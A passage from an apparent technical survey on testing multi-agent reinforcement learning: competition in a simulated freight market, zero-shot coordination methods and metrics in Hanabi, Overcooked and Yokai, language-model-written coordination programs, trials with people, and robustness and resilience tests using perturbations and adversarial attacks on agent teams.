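A policy can also fail because other agents compete with it for the same partners. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 in a simulated freight market, where shippers need goods moved and carriers offer to move them. Nine negotiating programs played both roles, and every shipper bargained over a price with every carrier. A matching procedure then paired them, with shippers preferring the lowest agreed price and carriers the highest. A carrier could therefore agree on a good price and still lose the shipment to a cheaper rival.

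One program was a reinforcement learning policy trained in isolated negotiations against one opponent at a time. Its reward depended only on the price it agreed, and it had never lost a deal to a competitor. It faced rivals throughout the tournament, but the number of customers varied. The balanced market had nine shippers and nine carriers. In the other two conditions, the researchers removed two programs from one side, rotating through every possible pair. The table gives results for five carriers. The margin is the agreed price minus a reference price for the route, and is zero when a carrier gets no match.

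| Carrier | Matched, balanced market | Matched, carriers scarce | Matched, shippers scarce | Average margin, shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in isolated negotiations | 62% | 84% | 16% | $40.80 |
| Learned with rivals present | 92% | 93% | 92% | $36.40 |
| Search program | 69% | 82% | 23% | $30.60 |
| Price optimiser | 79% | 87% | 76% | $75.40 |
| Simple fixed rules | 93% | 93% | 94% | −$62.10 |

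The policy trained in isolation earned more than any other carrier when carriers were scarce, but its match rate fell to 16% when shippers were scarce. With nine carriers and seven shippers, at least two carriers had to go unmatched, and most often these were this policy and the search program, which also did not account for rivals.

Its earnings held up better than its match rate. It still ranked fifth of nine by average margin, because the few deals it won were worth about $255 each, compared with about $146 in the balanced market. It seems to have kept asking for high prices and lost most shipments to cheaper carriers. The simple rules won nearly every time, but at prices that lost money.

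de Avila-Armenta and colleagues trained a second policy with one or two rivals and rewarded it for good prices only when it won the match. Its match rate stayed above 90% in every condition, but so did that of the simple rules, which involved no training at all. The steady match rate is therefore weak evidence that training with rivals taught the policy to compete. It also earned little, which the researchers attribute to a flaw in its training. One of its inputs should have told it how its other negotiations were going, but the value never changed during training, so the policy couldn't learn to hold out for more when it had good alternatives.

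The researchers work for a company that develops freight-negotiation software. They tested one trained policy of each kind in a market with invented prices, and another random seed might have produced a policy that conceded more readily. But if they had run only the condition with scarce carriers, the policy trained in isolation would have looked like the best of the nine carriers.

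## Partners never met in training

An unfamiliar partner is usually trained to raise the team's score, unlike an adversarial one, but can still lower it by having learned a different strategy. Unfamiliar partners can't avoid this problem in the button game, because nothing favors left over right.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar game in which partners who never trained together can still coordinate reliably. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because they are worth more. Those nine are interchangeable, so the choice varies by chance between training runs. Two policies from separate runs therefore match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 every time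 if both pulled the tenth lever.

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a partner on first meeting, without joint training. Hu and colleagues give the example of several companies whose self-driving cars will meet on the road. The companies can agree on a training method in advance but can't train their cars together, so they need a method that produces policies that cooperate well even when trained separately.

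*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) introduces *label-free coordination*, a formal version of this problem. The task is to find the best training method to recommend to players who will face a randomly chosen game and whose names for the actions carry no shared meaning. The players can rely only on the structure of the game, whereas people can usually draw on shared meanings too. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same obvious place to meet.

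### Measuring cross-play

Suppose a researcher runs one training method S times with different seeds, producing policies π<sup>(1)</sup> to π<sup>(S)</sup>. Each policy has two halves, one for each seat. The cross-play score of two policies a and b averages over the two ways of seating them:

$$\text{XP}(a,b)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(a_1,b_2)+J(b_1,a_2)\big]$$

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average this score over policies paired with themselves, which gives the self-play score, and over all pairs of different policies, which gives inter-seed cross-play:

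$$\text{SP}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i}\text{XP}(\pi^{(i)},\pi^{(i)}),\qquad \text{IXP}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\text{XP}(\pi^{(i)},\pi^{(j)})$$

The gap, SP − IXP, is the score a policy loses when its copy is replaced by a partner it didn't train with. If three runs of the lever game settle on the second, fifth and fifth levers, SP is 1. Two of the six ordered pairs of different runs match, so IXP is 0.33 and the gap is 0.67. With many runs IXP would approach 0.11, so these three seeds would overestimate how well the policies work with new partners.

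A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores can come from playing badly with everyone. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one method on Forced Coordination, an *Overcooked* kitchen, where it averaged only 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play. Their own method had a larger gap of 33 but played far better with unfamiliar partners, scoring 193 in self-play and 160 in cross-play.

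### Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Each correct card earns a point, for a maximum of 25. A player can spend a shared token to give a partner a hint, pointing out all of that partner's cards of one colour or one number. Three mistakes end the game. Some researchers then set the score to zero, while Hu and colleagues let the team keep its points, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

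Hints are scarce in the card game Hanabi, so good players give them extra meaning. Policies trained separately can give the same hint different meanings. In one pairing that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second.

In *Overcooked*, two cooks who can both see the whole kitchen need to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. *Overcooked V2* restricts each cook's view and gives the two cooks different information. Some of its kitchens also require the pair to establish a convention during the game, so a policy that always follows the same routine will fail with some partners.

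Yokai is a card game about memory and shared knowledge. Players take turns secretly looking at face-down cards and moving them, trying to group the cards by colour. They can communicate only through a few hints. Each player has to keep track of what it has seen and what its partner probably knows. The benchmark has versions with 9 and 16 cards, and with perfect or imperfect memory.

### Training methods for unfamiliar partners

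Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes the objective of self-play. Let Φ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. The learner then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

where φ(π₂) is the partner's half of the policy after a random relabelling. If the policy pulls the fifth lever, its relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the policy averages 0.11. The odd lever has no equivalent and stays where it is, so pulling it earns 0.9. Relabelling both players in the same way never changes the score. The objective therefore equals the average score of two players who each relabel independently, as strangers in effect do when they break ties in their own ways.

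In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the colours separately for each player during training. Hu and colleagues trained twelve policies per method, varying the seed and the network design. A strong self-play method scored 23.97 with itself and 2.52 in cross-play, and adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Training the network to predict which cards were playable also helped, and using it with Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 22.07.

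The shuffling does not remove every arbitrary convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are named. The designer also has to know the game's symmetries in advance, and these can be hard to identify.

Off-Belief Learning controls how a policy interprets its partner's past actions. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) explains its levels. A level 1 policy relies only on what the game reveals, such as the literal content of a hint, and infers nothing from the partner's choice to give it. Each higher-level policy assumes its partner is one level below it. Policies from separate training runs tend to be compatible because they all build on the same literal reading. The method needs a simulator that can generate imagined continuations of the game, and training several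 levels takes more computation.

High-entropy training rewards a policy for spreading its probability across actions. If the reward is strong enough, the policy tends to treat equivalent options alike instead of arbitrarily committing to one. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that in some games this requires so much randomness that returns are poor.

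Another approach is to train a policy with many different partners. Fictitious Co-Play first trains a population of self-play agents and saves copies from earlier stages of their training, which serve as less skilled partners. A new policy then learns to work with all of them. It is hard to know whether the population covers the partners the policy will eventually meet.

Kang and colleagues create variety by penalising partners for approaching certain states chosen from those seen during training. The partners must find other ways to do the task, and the main policy trains with them and with copies of itself. In one test, four agents had to reach four different destinations, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play scored 990 with itself and 77 in cross-play, Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 and 236, and the new method scored 982 and 957.

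### Language models that write policies

Chirra and colleagues tried a different approach in November 2026, asking a language model to read a description of a game and write a program that would coordinate well with independently written partners. The model worked as a coding agent, so it could edit files, run code and revise its program based on the results. It had two hours and no access to the internet or the simulator's source code. It could test a program only by having it play with other programs from the same session, usually a copy of the same program. The finished program played without help from the model.

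Chirra and colleagues did six runs per model, each starting in a fresh workspace with differently worded instructions, so identical prompts couldn't explain a match between programs. They played 1,024 games for each pairing. The table gives self-play and inter-seed cross-play scores, in that order, for the six Overcooked V2 kitchens. A negative score means a pair lost more points than it earned.

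| Method | Demo Cook, simple | Demo Cook, wide | Grounded, simple | Grounded, ring | Test-time, simple | Test-time, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 / 36 | 195 / 40 | 154 / −55 | 164 / −12 | 145 / −81 | 194 / −30 |
| Other-Play | 149 / 47 | 162 / 62 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −9 | 121 / −3 | 175 / −11 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22 / 1 | 45 / 13 | 64 / 46 | 86 / 6 | 35 / 6 | 95 / 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 198 / 191 | 213 / 211 | 138 / 137 | 152 / 150 | 161 / 155 | 214 / 177 |
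| Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 / 196 | 212 / 203 | 134 / 134 | 158 / 130 | 174 / 172 | 231 / 218 |

The highest cross-play score by an earlier method in any of these kitchens was 112, from a method not shown here. In every kitchen, all four of the main language models tested beat every earlier method in the comparison. In the simple Grounded kitchen, their programs scored lower than self-play policies when paired with themselves, but they lost little when paired with unfamiliar partners, much like players who choose the 0.9 lever.

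In the Test-time kitchens, a pair must form a convention during the game. Some of the programs signal which convention they plan to follow, detect when the partner departs from it, and switch to a new one.

In nine-card Yokai with perfect memory, the best earlier cross-play score was 4.8, from Other-Play. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3 and Claude Fable 5.1's scored 7.0. With imperfect memory, Other-Play scored zero even in self-play, while the two models' programs scored 6.5 and 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version, though over only 25 games. Both models' programs scored 8.0 in the 16-card game, where ordinary self-play training had failed completely.

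In the tested versions of Overcooked V2 and Yokai, pairs of programs written by different models also did better than the best earlier method had done when its agents were paired across training seeds. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead of telling the models to prepare for strangers, the more capable models achieved higher self-play scores but also had larger gaps between self-play and cross-play.

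The models might have learned about these games from their training text, so the researchers tested what they knew. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens or describe the coordination problems they pose. Both Claude models named all six, but none of the four models could reconstruct a kitchen exactly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens, where the programs again worked well across runs and across models.

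The new kitchens are stronger evidence than the quiz, because a model can know how people usually play *Overcooked* without knowing what a benchmark calls its maps. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the contribution of prior knowledge, and that knowledge shared between runs may help the programs coordinate. Six runs of one language model are less independent than six networks that start from random weights. What the model learned from text can work like labels on the levers. People also coordinate with strangers partly through shared knowledge, so relying on it isn't necessarily a flaw if the aim is to work with people. The researchers warn against treating results in simulated games as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

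### How much inter-seed cross-play predicts

The companies in the self-driving example would each write their own code, and small choices in the code might lead to different conventions. Wolski and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by training Other-Play policies for Yokai with 22 versions of the code. The versions differed in details such as the type of network, its initial weights and how the learning rate changed during training. They trained each version with eight seeds, which produced 176 policies, and discarded 11 versions whose self-play scores were too low.

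Policies from the same version averaged 4.89 in cross-play, and policies from different versions averaged 4.85. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 4.61 to 5.17, so the data would also fit a loss of roughly 0.3 points from pairing different versions. For this method, pairing seeds seems to be a reasonable substitute for pairing implementations. The study covers one game, one coordination method and one learning algorithm, and the same team made all the versions by changing settings. Implementations written by separate teams from a written description might differ more.

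Partners developed in a different way are a harder test. Chirra and colleagues paired Hanabi policies with two kinds of bot that the researchers had not trained and the policies had not trained with. The AH2AC2 bots learned from records of human games. Hanabi players wrote the Will-Hanabi bot to follow the H-group conventions, a set of agreed meanings for hints and plays. In this experiment, it used only the most basic level of them.

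| Method | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | Human-trained bots | Convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
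| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High-entropy training has the best inter-seed cross-play score in the table but the worst score with the human-trained bots. Choosing it over level 4 Off-Belief Learning for its 0.67-point advantage in cross-play would mean scoring about eight points lower with those bots. The two versions of Off-Belief Learning, which also use different learning algorithms, show the same reversal on a smaller scale.

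Inter-seed cross-play shows whether a method reliably arrives at compatible conventions, but not whether anyone else uses them. For example, a method that always taught its policies to drive on the left would get a perfect score, but its cars would still crash in a country where everyone else drives on the right.

The hybrid policies combine a language model's program with ordinary training. The program follows the written conventions but keeps track of a long game less well than a neural network can. Chirra and colleagues therefore trained a network by self-play with an added penalty for departing from the program's choices:

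$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a_{\text{code}}\mid\tau)\big]$$

Here 𝓛<sub>SP</sub> is the self-play loss, a<sub>code</sub> is the action the program would choose, and τ is what the player has seen and done so far. The weight λ was 0.2. The resulting policies kept the high self-play and cross-play scores of the other networks and did best with both kinds of bot. With the convention-following bot, they scored higher than the 21.05 that bot scores with a copy of itself.

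The last column favors the hybrids and the coding agents in the "with conventions" condition, because only they had a written description of the conventions that the bot follows. It mostly measures how well a policy can follow written instructions. Results with the human-trained bots are a fairer comparison, although the H-group text may have helped there too.

### Bots that imitate people

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built the AH2AC2 bots from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games played on a Hanabi website. They first trained networks to predict the human player's next move. These imitators were fragile because one odd move could lead them into situations that weren't in the recorded games. When playing with copies of itself, one two-player imitator scored zero in 11% of games and the other in 18%.

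The researchers then improved the bots by self-play, with a penalty for straying from the imitators' move probabilities. The share of two-player games that ended with a score of zero fell to 0.1% or less. Both finished two-player bots gave the human player's actual move the highest probability 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points below the imitators they started from. They gave a hint on 45% and 48% of the turns when one was available, compared with 47% in the human games.

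Other researchers can't download the bots. They register an experiment in advance and get 1,000 games through a website, which makes it hard to train a policy against the bots used to test it. On the first two-player leaderboard, level 4 Off-Belief Learning had the highest average, 21.04, without using any human games. Fictitious Co-Play averaged 14.01, even though its training population had 144 partners. Other-Play averaged 13.91 but had a median of 19, presumably because a sizeable minority of its games ended in zero.

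The bots resemble players who follow the H-group conventions, as everyone in the records did, though players combined the conventions in different ways. In the 1,858 two-player games the researchers released, the lowest score was 13 and the average was 23.37. Beginners, or experienced players who don't know the conventions, would be quite different partners. The checks compare the bots with recorded play, but Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate test would be to have people play with them.

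### Trials with people

In *Overcooked*, a few studies have tested the same policies with imitation bots and with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) recruited 73 people for *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their method first trains a population of partners by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens. It then trains a new policy with those partners in similarly varied kitchens. The new policy also learns to predict what will happen next, including its partner's actions.

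Each participant played one game with each of six methods, in random order, in one of two kitchens. The new method scored highest, and participants rated it as the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other five methods had trained specifically for those kitchens. It also came first in cross-play and with bots that imitate human players.

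Kang and colleagues got a similar result with 40 participants. Their state-blocking method scored highest in all five kitchens, with both imitation bots and people. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery.

These studies suggest that imitation bots can help researchers pick out a good method, but they tested the bots on a fairly easy case. In each study, the researchers' own method led on every measure, so testing with the bots only had to reveal a clear leader. It is less certain whether it would correctly rank two methods that perform similarly. Each bot in the study by Zhang and colleagues also learned from recordings of only three to five games.

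Coordination is also harder when partners move out of sight. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had 66 people play a cooking game in which the policy could see only a seven-by-seven window around itself. Their method trains the policy to estimate where an unseen partner is and what the partner will do next. It scored higher than the two alternatives, and participants ranked it first most often. It also did best in tests with 12 artificial partners kept out of training.

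Early Hanabi trials with people gave researchers less reason to rely on tests among AI agents. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. The self-play bot scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with versions that differed only in random seed, but it averaged 9.15 points with people, and 85% of those games ended early because the team made three mistakes. The Other-Play bot averaged 15.75 points with people, and 45% of its games ended early for the same reason. Both bots played the same 20 decks, and the Other-Play bot did better on 15 of them.

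*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes two large Hanabi experiments in which human experts also scored surprisingly low when paired with a varied set of strangers. A poor score with a human partner is therefore not always caused by the policy, and scores from pairs of human strangers would be a useful baseline. The method tested in these experiments, which keeps its play close to a policy learned from human games, did better than a policy trained simply as a best response to an imitation bot.

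People may also prefer a partner they score lower with. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that players regarded rule-based Hanabi agents as better teammates than learned ones, even though the best learned agent had a slightly higher average score with people.

Siu and colleagues examined these preferences in a trial with 241 people. Each participant played four games with one bot and four with another, then rated them on teamwork, trust and predictability. Off-Belief Learning agents got some of the highest ratings, so learned agents can be popular partners. Two other agents, including one trained with Other-Play, had done best with bots trained with other methods, but participants gave them low ratings.

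With a randomly moving bot excluded, the correlation between teamwork ratings and the scores people achieved with each bot was only 0.20. The ratings' correlation with inter-seed cross-play was 0.23, and with cross-play against bots from other methods it was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The trial had only eight bots, so a different selection could easily have changed these figures.

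Participants could also press a button whenever a bot's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed a bot playing a card, the bot had enough information to know that the card would not fit. Bots rarely make such moves when they play with each other, so the moves would barely change a cross-play average, but they seem to strongly affect whether people trust a partner.

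## Noise, faults and changed conditions

A policy can also fail with familiar co-players. A sensor may give false readings, a motor may not respond to a command, or the road may be icier than any in training. To test for such failures, researchers freeze a team of policies and introduce deliberate disturbances, called perturbations, into the simulator while the team is running.

### Kinds of perturbation

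A perturbation can change what agents observe, what they do, or their environment. It can affect one agent or the whole team, and the tester can pick it at random or search for one that does harm. Li and colleagues combined these options into 13 tests for cooperative teams. Twelve of the tests apply each kind of observation and action perturbation in the table, once to a single agent and once to all agents. The thirteenth perturbs the environment.

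| What changes | Random | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Noise, as from an imperfect sensor | The small change that most alters the agent's next choice | Changes chosen by an adversary trained to lower the team's reward |
| Actions | Random actions | The action that looks worst for the team at that moment | Actions chosen by an adversary trained to lower the team's reward |
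| Environment | Random physical settings, such as larger obstacles | Not tested | Not tested |

A greedy perturbation aims only at the current step. For observations, the attack looks for a false observation ŝ, close to the true observation s, that solves

$$\max_{\hat{s}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big)$$

where D<sub>KL</sub> measures how much two probability distributions differ. The attack changes the agent's behaviour as much as it can, whether or not the new behaviour harms the team. A learned attack looks further ahead. Testers train it by reinforcement learning, like the adversarial opponents described earlier, to lower the team's reward over a whole episode.

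The environment test's scores are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues vary some settings that are physical, such as the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity, and others that change the scoring, such as the penalty for a collision between drones. If a team's return falls because the penalty went up, the drones may be flying exactly as well as before.

### A faulty car in a convoy

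In the action tests, a disturbed agent follows the mixture (1 − ε)π + επ̂ described earlier, so the disturbing policy π̂ replaces the trained policy π with probability ε at each step. Consider a convoy of eight cars, similar to one of the study's traffic tasks, in which each car tries to keep a safe distance from the one in front. Suppose the fourth car has a fault with ε = 0.2, and the disturbing policy always accelerates. The table shows the fourth car's action probabilities when it should usually hold its speed.

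| | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Disturbing policy | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty car | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The faulty car accelerates almost three times as often as it should. On most steps its trained policy is back in control and brakes because the car is too close to the third car. The fifth car is then following a car that surges and slows down, which cars without faults rarely did in training. If the fifth car overreacts, the sixth car has the same problem. The convoy can perform badly even though only one of its eight cars is faulty.

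With a random fault, the car would sometimes brake and sometimes accelerate when it should hold its speed, so some of the errors would cancel out. A learned fault could do more damage with fewer wrong moves, for example by making the car drive normally until the leader slows down and then accelerate.

Li and colleagues use a lower ε of 0.1 when they perturb the whole team. A convoy of eight cars then averages 0.8 disturbed actions per step, compared with 0.2 when a single car has ε = 0.2. But each car is disturbed only a tenth of the time, so the others never have to deal with a persistently unreliable neighbour. For the harshest single-agent test, the paper's main text gives ε = 0.2, but an appendix states that the learned disturbance controls the agent on every step.

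It also matters which agent fails. Zhou and Liu, in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an attack can change one agent's action without making the team fail, so they look for the agents whose mistakes would do the most harm. They first run the frozen team with some random actions mixed in and train a network to estimate the team's future reward for any combination of actions. At each step, they then use an evolutionary search over 400 candidates to look for the victims and actions with the lowest estimate. Finally, the attack alters those victims' observations slightly so that they choose the harmful actions.

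This attack can switch victims at every step, whereas testers have to retrain an ordinary learned adversary for each new set of victims. Zhou and Liu tested it on teams of army units in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), with one or two victims at a time. They report that it is especially effective when there are few victims.

### Withstanding a disturbance and recovering from it

A power grid is robust if it keeps most homes supplied during a storm. If it goes dark but comes back soon after the storm, it is resilient. Li and colleagues measure robustness as the average return while a disturbance continues. To measure resilience, they run the policy under the disturbance, record the state it ends up in, switch the disturbance off, and start a new episode from that state:

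$$J_{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\Big[\sum_{t\geq t_u}\gamma^{t}r_t\;\Big|\;s_{t_u}=s_u\Big]$$

Here u is the disturbance, t<sub>u</sub> the time at which it stops, and s<sub>u</sub> the state in which it leaves the team.

Two examples with simulated drones show that a team can be resilient or robust without being both. In the first, the team is resilient but not robust. Two drones fly to separate goals while a greedy attack adds small errors to their observations. Both get close to their goals, but the errors keep pushing them off target. Once the attack stops, they reach their goals even from the positions where it left them.

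In the second example, two drones fly to the same goal in an environment with more and larger obstacles than in training. They get there with only minor collisions. The tester then removes the extra obstacles and restarts the drones from where they ended up, close to the goal. One accelerates too hard, overshoots and has to turn back, and neither manages to settle at the goal. In training they had always started farther away. This team is robust but not resilient. (The appendix that describes the examples has the two labels the wrong way round.)

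The two measurements aren't fully separate, because the policy's behaviour during the disturbance determines where its recovery begins. A policy that ends the disturbance far off course has more to recover from than one that stayed close. Starting every policy from the same set of disturbed states would make their recovery easier to compare.

### What 82,620 experiments found

The four test environments that Li and colleagues call "real-world" are all simulators. The first two model real robots, and policies trained in them can in principle run on the physical machines, but that would be a separate test. The other two simulate traffic and power networks.

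| Environment | What the agents control | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Two hands that stack blocks, swing a cup or throw and catch objects | 6 |
| Drones | One quadrotor each, flying in formation or around obstacles | 6 |
| Traffic | Traffic lights on an artificial five-by-five grid, or cars in a convoy | 3 |
| Voltage | Solar-power inverters in networks with 6, 22 or 38 agents | 3 |

The traffic simulator also includes a task based on 28 intersections in Monaco. The researchers left it out because its agents differ in what they observe and do, so none of the traffic tasks they tested has the layout of a real city.

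They trained teams with three methods, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. Starting from default settings, they changed one hyperparameter at a time (a setting that the researcher fixes before training, such as the size of the network), which gave 34 configurations. They used five seeds and tested each trained team in 27 settings: one without any disturbance, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience. With 18 tasks, this comes to

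$$5\times27\times18\times34=82{,}620$$

experiments. Each trained team accounts for 27 of them. The work took about 230,000 hours on graphics processors.

Teams that cooperated well without a disturbance also tended to do well under a mild one, but this relationship weakened as disturbances became more severe. For each kind of disturbance, Li and colleagues compared the loss in performance with how closely undisturbed scores tracked robustness scores. The correlation between the two was 0.85, and the equivalent figure for resilience was 0.76. Some of this is expected, because a disturbance that barely changes anyone's score can't change the ranking much. Even so, ordinary scores are a poor guide to which team will cope with a serious fault.

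Robustness to one kind of disturbance was also a poor predictor of robustness to another. Scores correlated more strongly between tests that disturbed the same thing, such as two tests of observation noise, than between tests that disturbed different things. Similarly, correlations were weaker between tests that disturbed one agent and tests that disturbed all of them than within either group. Li and colleagues call these groups of tests "uncorrelated", but their statistical tests show only that correlations are lower between groups than within them.

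The three training methods did not differ significantly in overall robustness, but they had different weaknesses that an average over all 13 tests would have hidden. MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations. MADDPG probably had this advantage because it adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, so its agents always trained with teammates that made mistakes.

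In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a hyperparameter had a larger effect than changing the training method. In the most sensitive task, a single change could shift robustness by 1,123%. Percentages are this large partly because the scale divides by the default team's advantage over an untrained team. If a disturbance removes most of that advantage, even a small change in return becomes a very large percentage.

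Some hyperparameter choices helped on average across the tasks, such as a higher learning rate for the critic, the network that estimates future rewards during training. Having all agents share one network hurt on average, but the effect depended heavily on the testbed. In extra experiments without disturbances, MAPPO scored 18.62 with sharing and 11.58 without it on one SMAC map. In a task where several agents control the legs of a simulated ant, it scored 12,256 with sharing and 17,261 without it. All three methods in the main study are policy gradient methods, so these findings may not carry over to other kinds of methods.

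The results for early stopping need more caution. Instead of keeping the final version of a team, Li and colleagues kept the version with the highest combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience, which raised robustness by an average of 13.62%. But they chose that version using the same disturbance tests that measured the gain, so it was bound to score well on them. A fairer check would use some disturbances to choose the version and others to test it.

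The same problem affects the largest improvements in the study. Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by 34.78% on average, but this was again measured with the scores used to choose the settings. When the researchers applied these settings to ERNIE, a method designed to train robust teams, its robustness improved by 65.83%. The researchers had not used ERNIE to choose the settings, but they tested it on the same tasks.

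### Policies that memorise a map

A policy can appear immune to observation noise because it ignores its observations. This can happen in SMAC, where each battle on a given map starts with the same units in the same places. On one map, for example, if the enemy also reacts in much the same way each time, a team of eight marines can win by repeating a fixed routine, such as advancing for six steps and then all firing at the same target.

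Ellis and colleagues' blind policies, described earlier, showed that such routines can work even for agents that can't see the battle. Noise in the enemy's reported positions or health would not affect a blind policy, so the policy would pass every test of that sort. But it would probably lose if the enemy started on the other side of the map.

SMACv2 removes this shortcut by randomizing teams and starting positions. Testers who use the original maps could first train a blind policy. If it wins on a map, good results there under observation noise are weak evidence of robustness.

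SMACv2 randomises teams and starting positions, drawing them from the same range in training and testing. A good score shows that policies respond to what they see, but they may still fail outside that range.

### Searching for conditions that cause failure

For the environment test, Li and colleagues took the worst of 50 random samples, which could easily miss a failure that needs an unusual combination of settings. Samvelyan developed MADRID, a method that searches for such combinations, and used it on TiZero, the simulated football policy that sometimes shoots into its own goal.

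MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball. For each cell it keeps an archive of starting situations, one for each of several reference policies. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a situation from the archive and change it slightly, for example by moving the ball or some of the players.
2. Estimate TiZero's regret in the new situation by comparing its result with that of the reference policy.
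3. Find the cell that the ball is now in. If the new situation has higher regret than the one stored there for the same reference policy, replace the old one.

Nobody knows the best policy for football, so MADRID estimates regret against the reference policy instead. Keeping a separate entry for each cell stops the archive from filling up with variations of one mistake in front of one goal.

MADRID's search found several kinds of failure, including own goals and one involving the offside rule. It doesn't show how often these failures would occur in a match, because MADRID can place the players in arrangements that would hardly ever arise in one. A tester would need records of ordinary play to estimate how much each weakness matters.

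MAESTRO, another method that Samvelyan presents, trains policies for two-player zero-sum games by using regret to choose the opponent and the environment together. The made-up regrets for a learner below show why choosing them separately can go wrong.

| | Open field | Few walls | Dense maze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
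| Average | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

Opponent A has the highest average regret of the opponents, and the dense maze has the highest of the environments. A method that picked the opponent and environment separately would train the learner against A in the maze, where regret is only 0.1. The learner's weakness is against B in the maze. MAESTRO can find this weakness because it keeps a population of opponents and stores a separate set of high-regret environments for each one. It then trains the learner on the opponent-environment pairs with the highest regret.

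Samvelyan trained policies this way in the grid game Laser Tag and in a two-car racing game. As training went on, MAESTRO selected Laser Tag levels with more walls and race tracks with more sharp turns. The tests used human-designed levels and tracks based on Formula 1 circuits, none of which had appeared in MAESTRO's training. On some of these, the opponents were specialists that had trained on the same level or track, which made the comparison demanding.

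### General suites and their multi-agent part

Most software for testing robustness to noise and faults is designed for a single learner. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks in which a tester can disturb the observed state, the observed reward, the actions or the environment. The disturbances can be random or adversarial and can occur at every step or only occasionally. In one option, a language model receives the current state and reward and returns a falsified state. This reduced a simulated four-legged robot's performance more than random noise from the same range did.

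Twelve of the tasks are multi-agent. Each divides a single simulated robot's joints among several agents, so they test teamwork within one body. The multi-agent experiments used only one of these tasks, a running robot with two agents controlling three joints each. MAPPO and a related method, IPPO, did worse when noise affected the agents' observations, actions or rewards. Disturbing only some of the agents did less harm.

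In those experiments, however, the noise was present during both training and testing. They therefore show how well the methods learn in noisy conditions, not how a policy trained without noise copes when noise first appears. Gu and colleagues tried both arrangements with a single learner, and performance fell faster when it had trained without noise. A multi-agent version of that comparison would be more relevant to a team that trains in a simulator and then works with real sensors.

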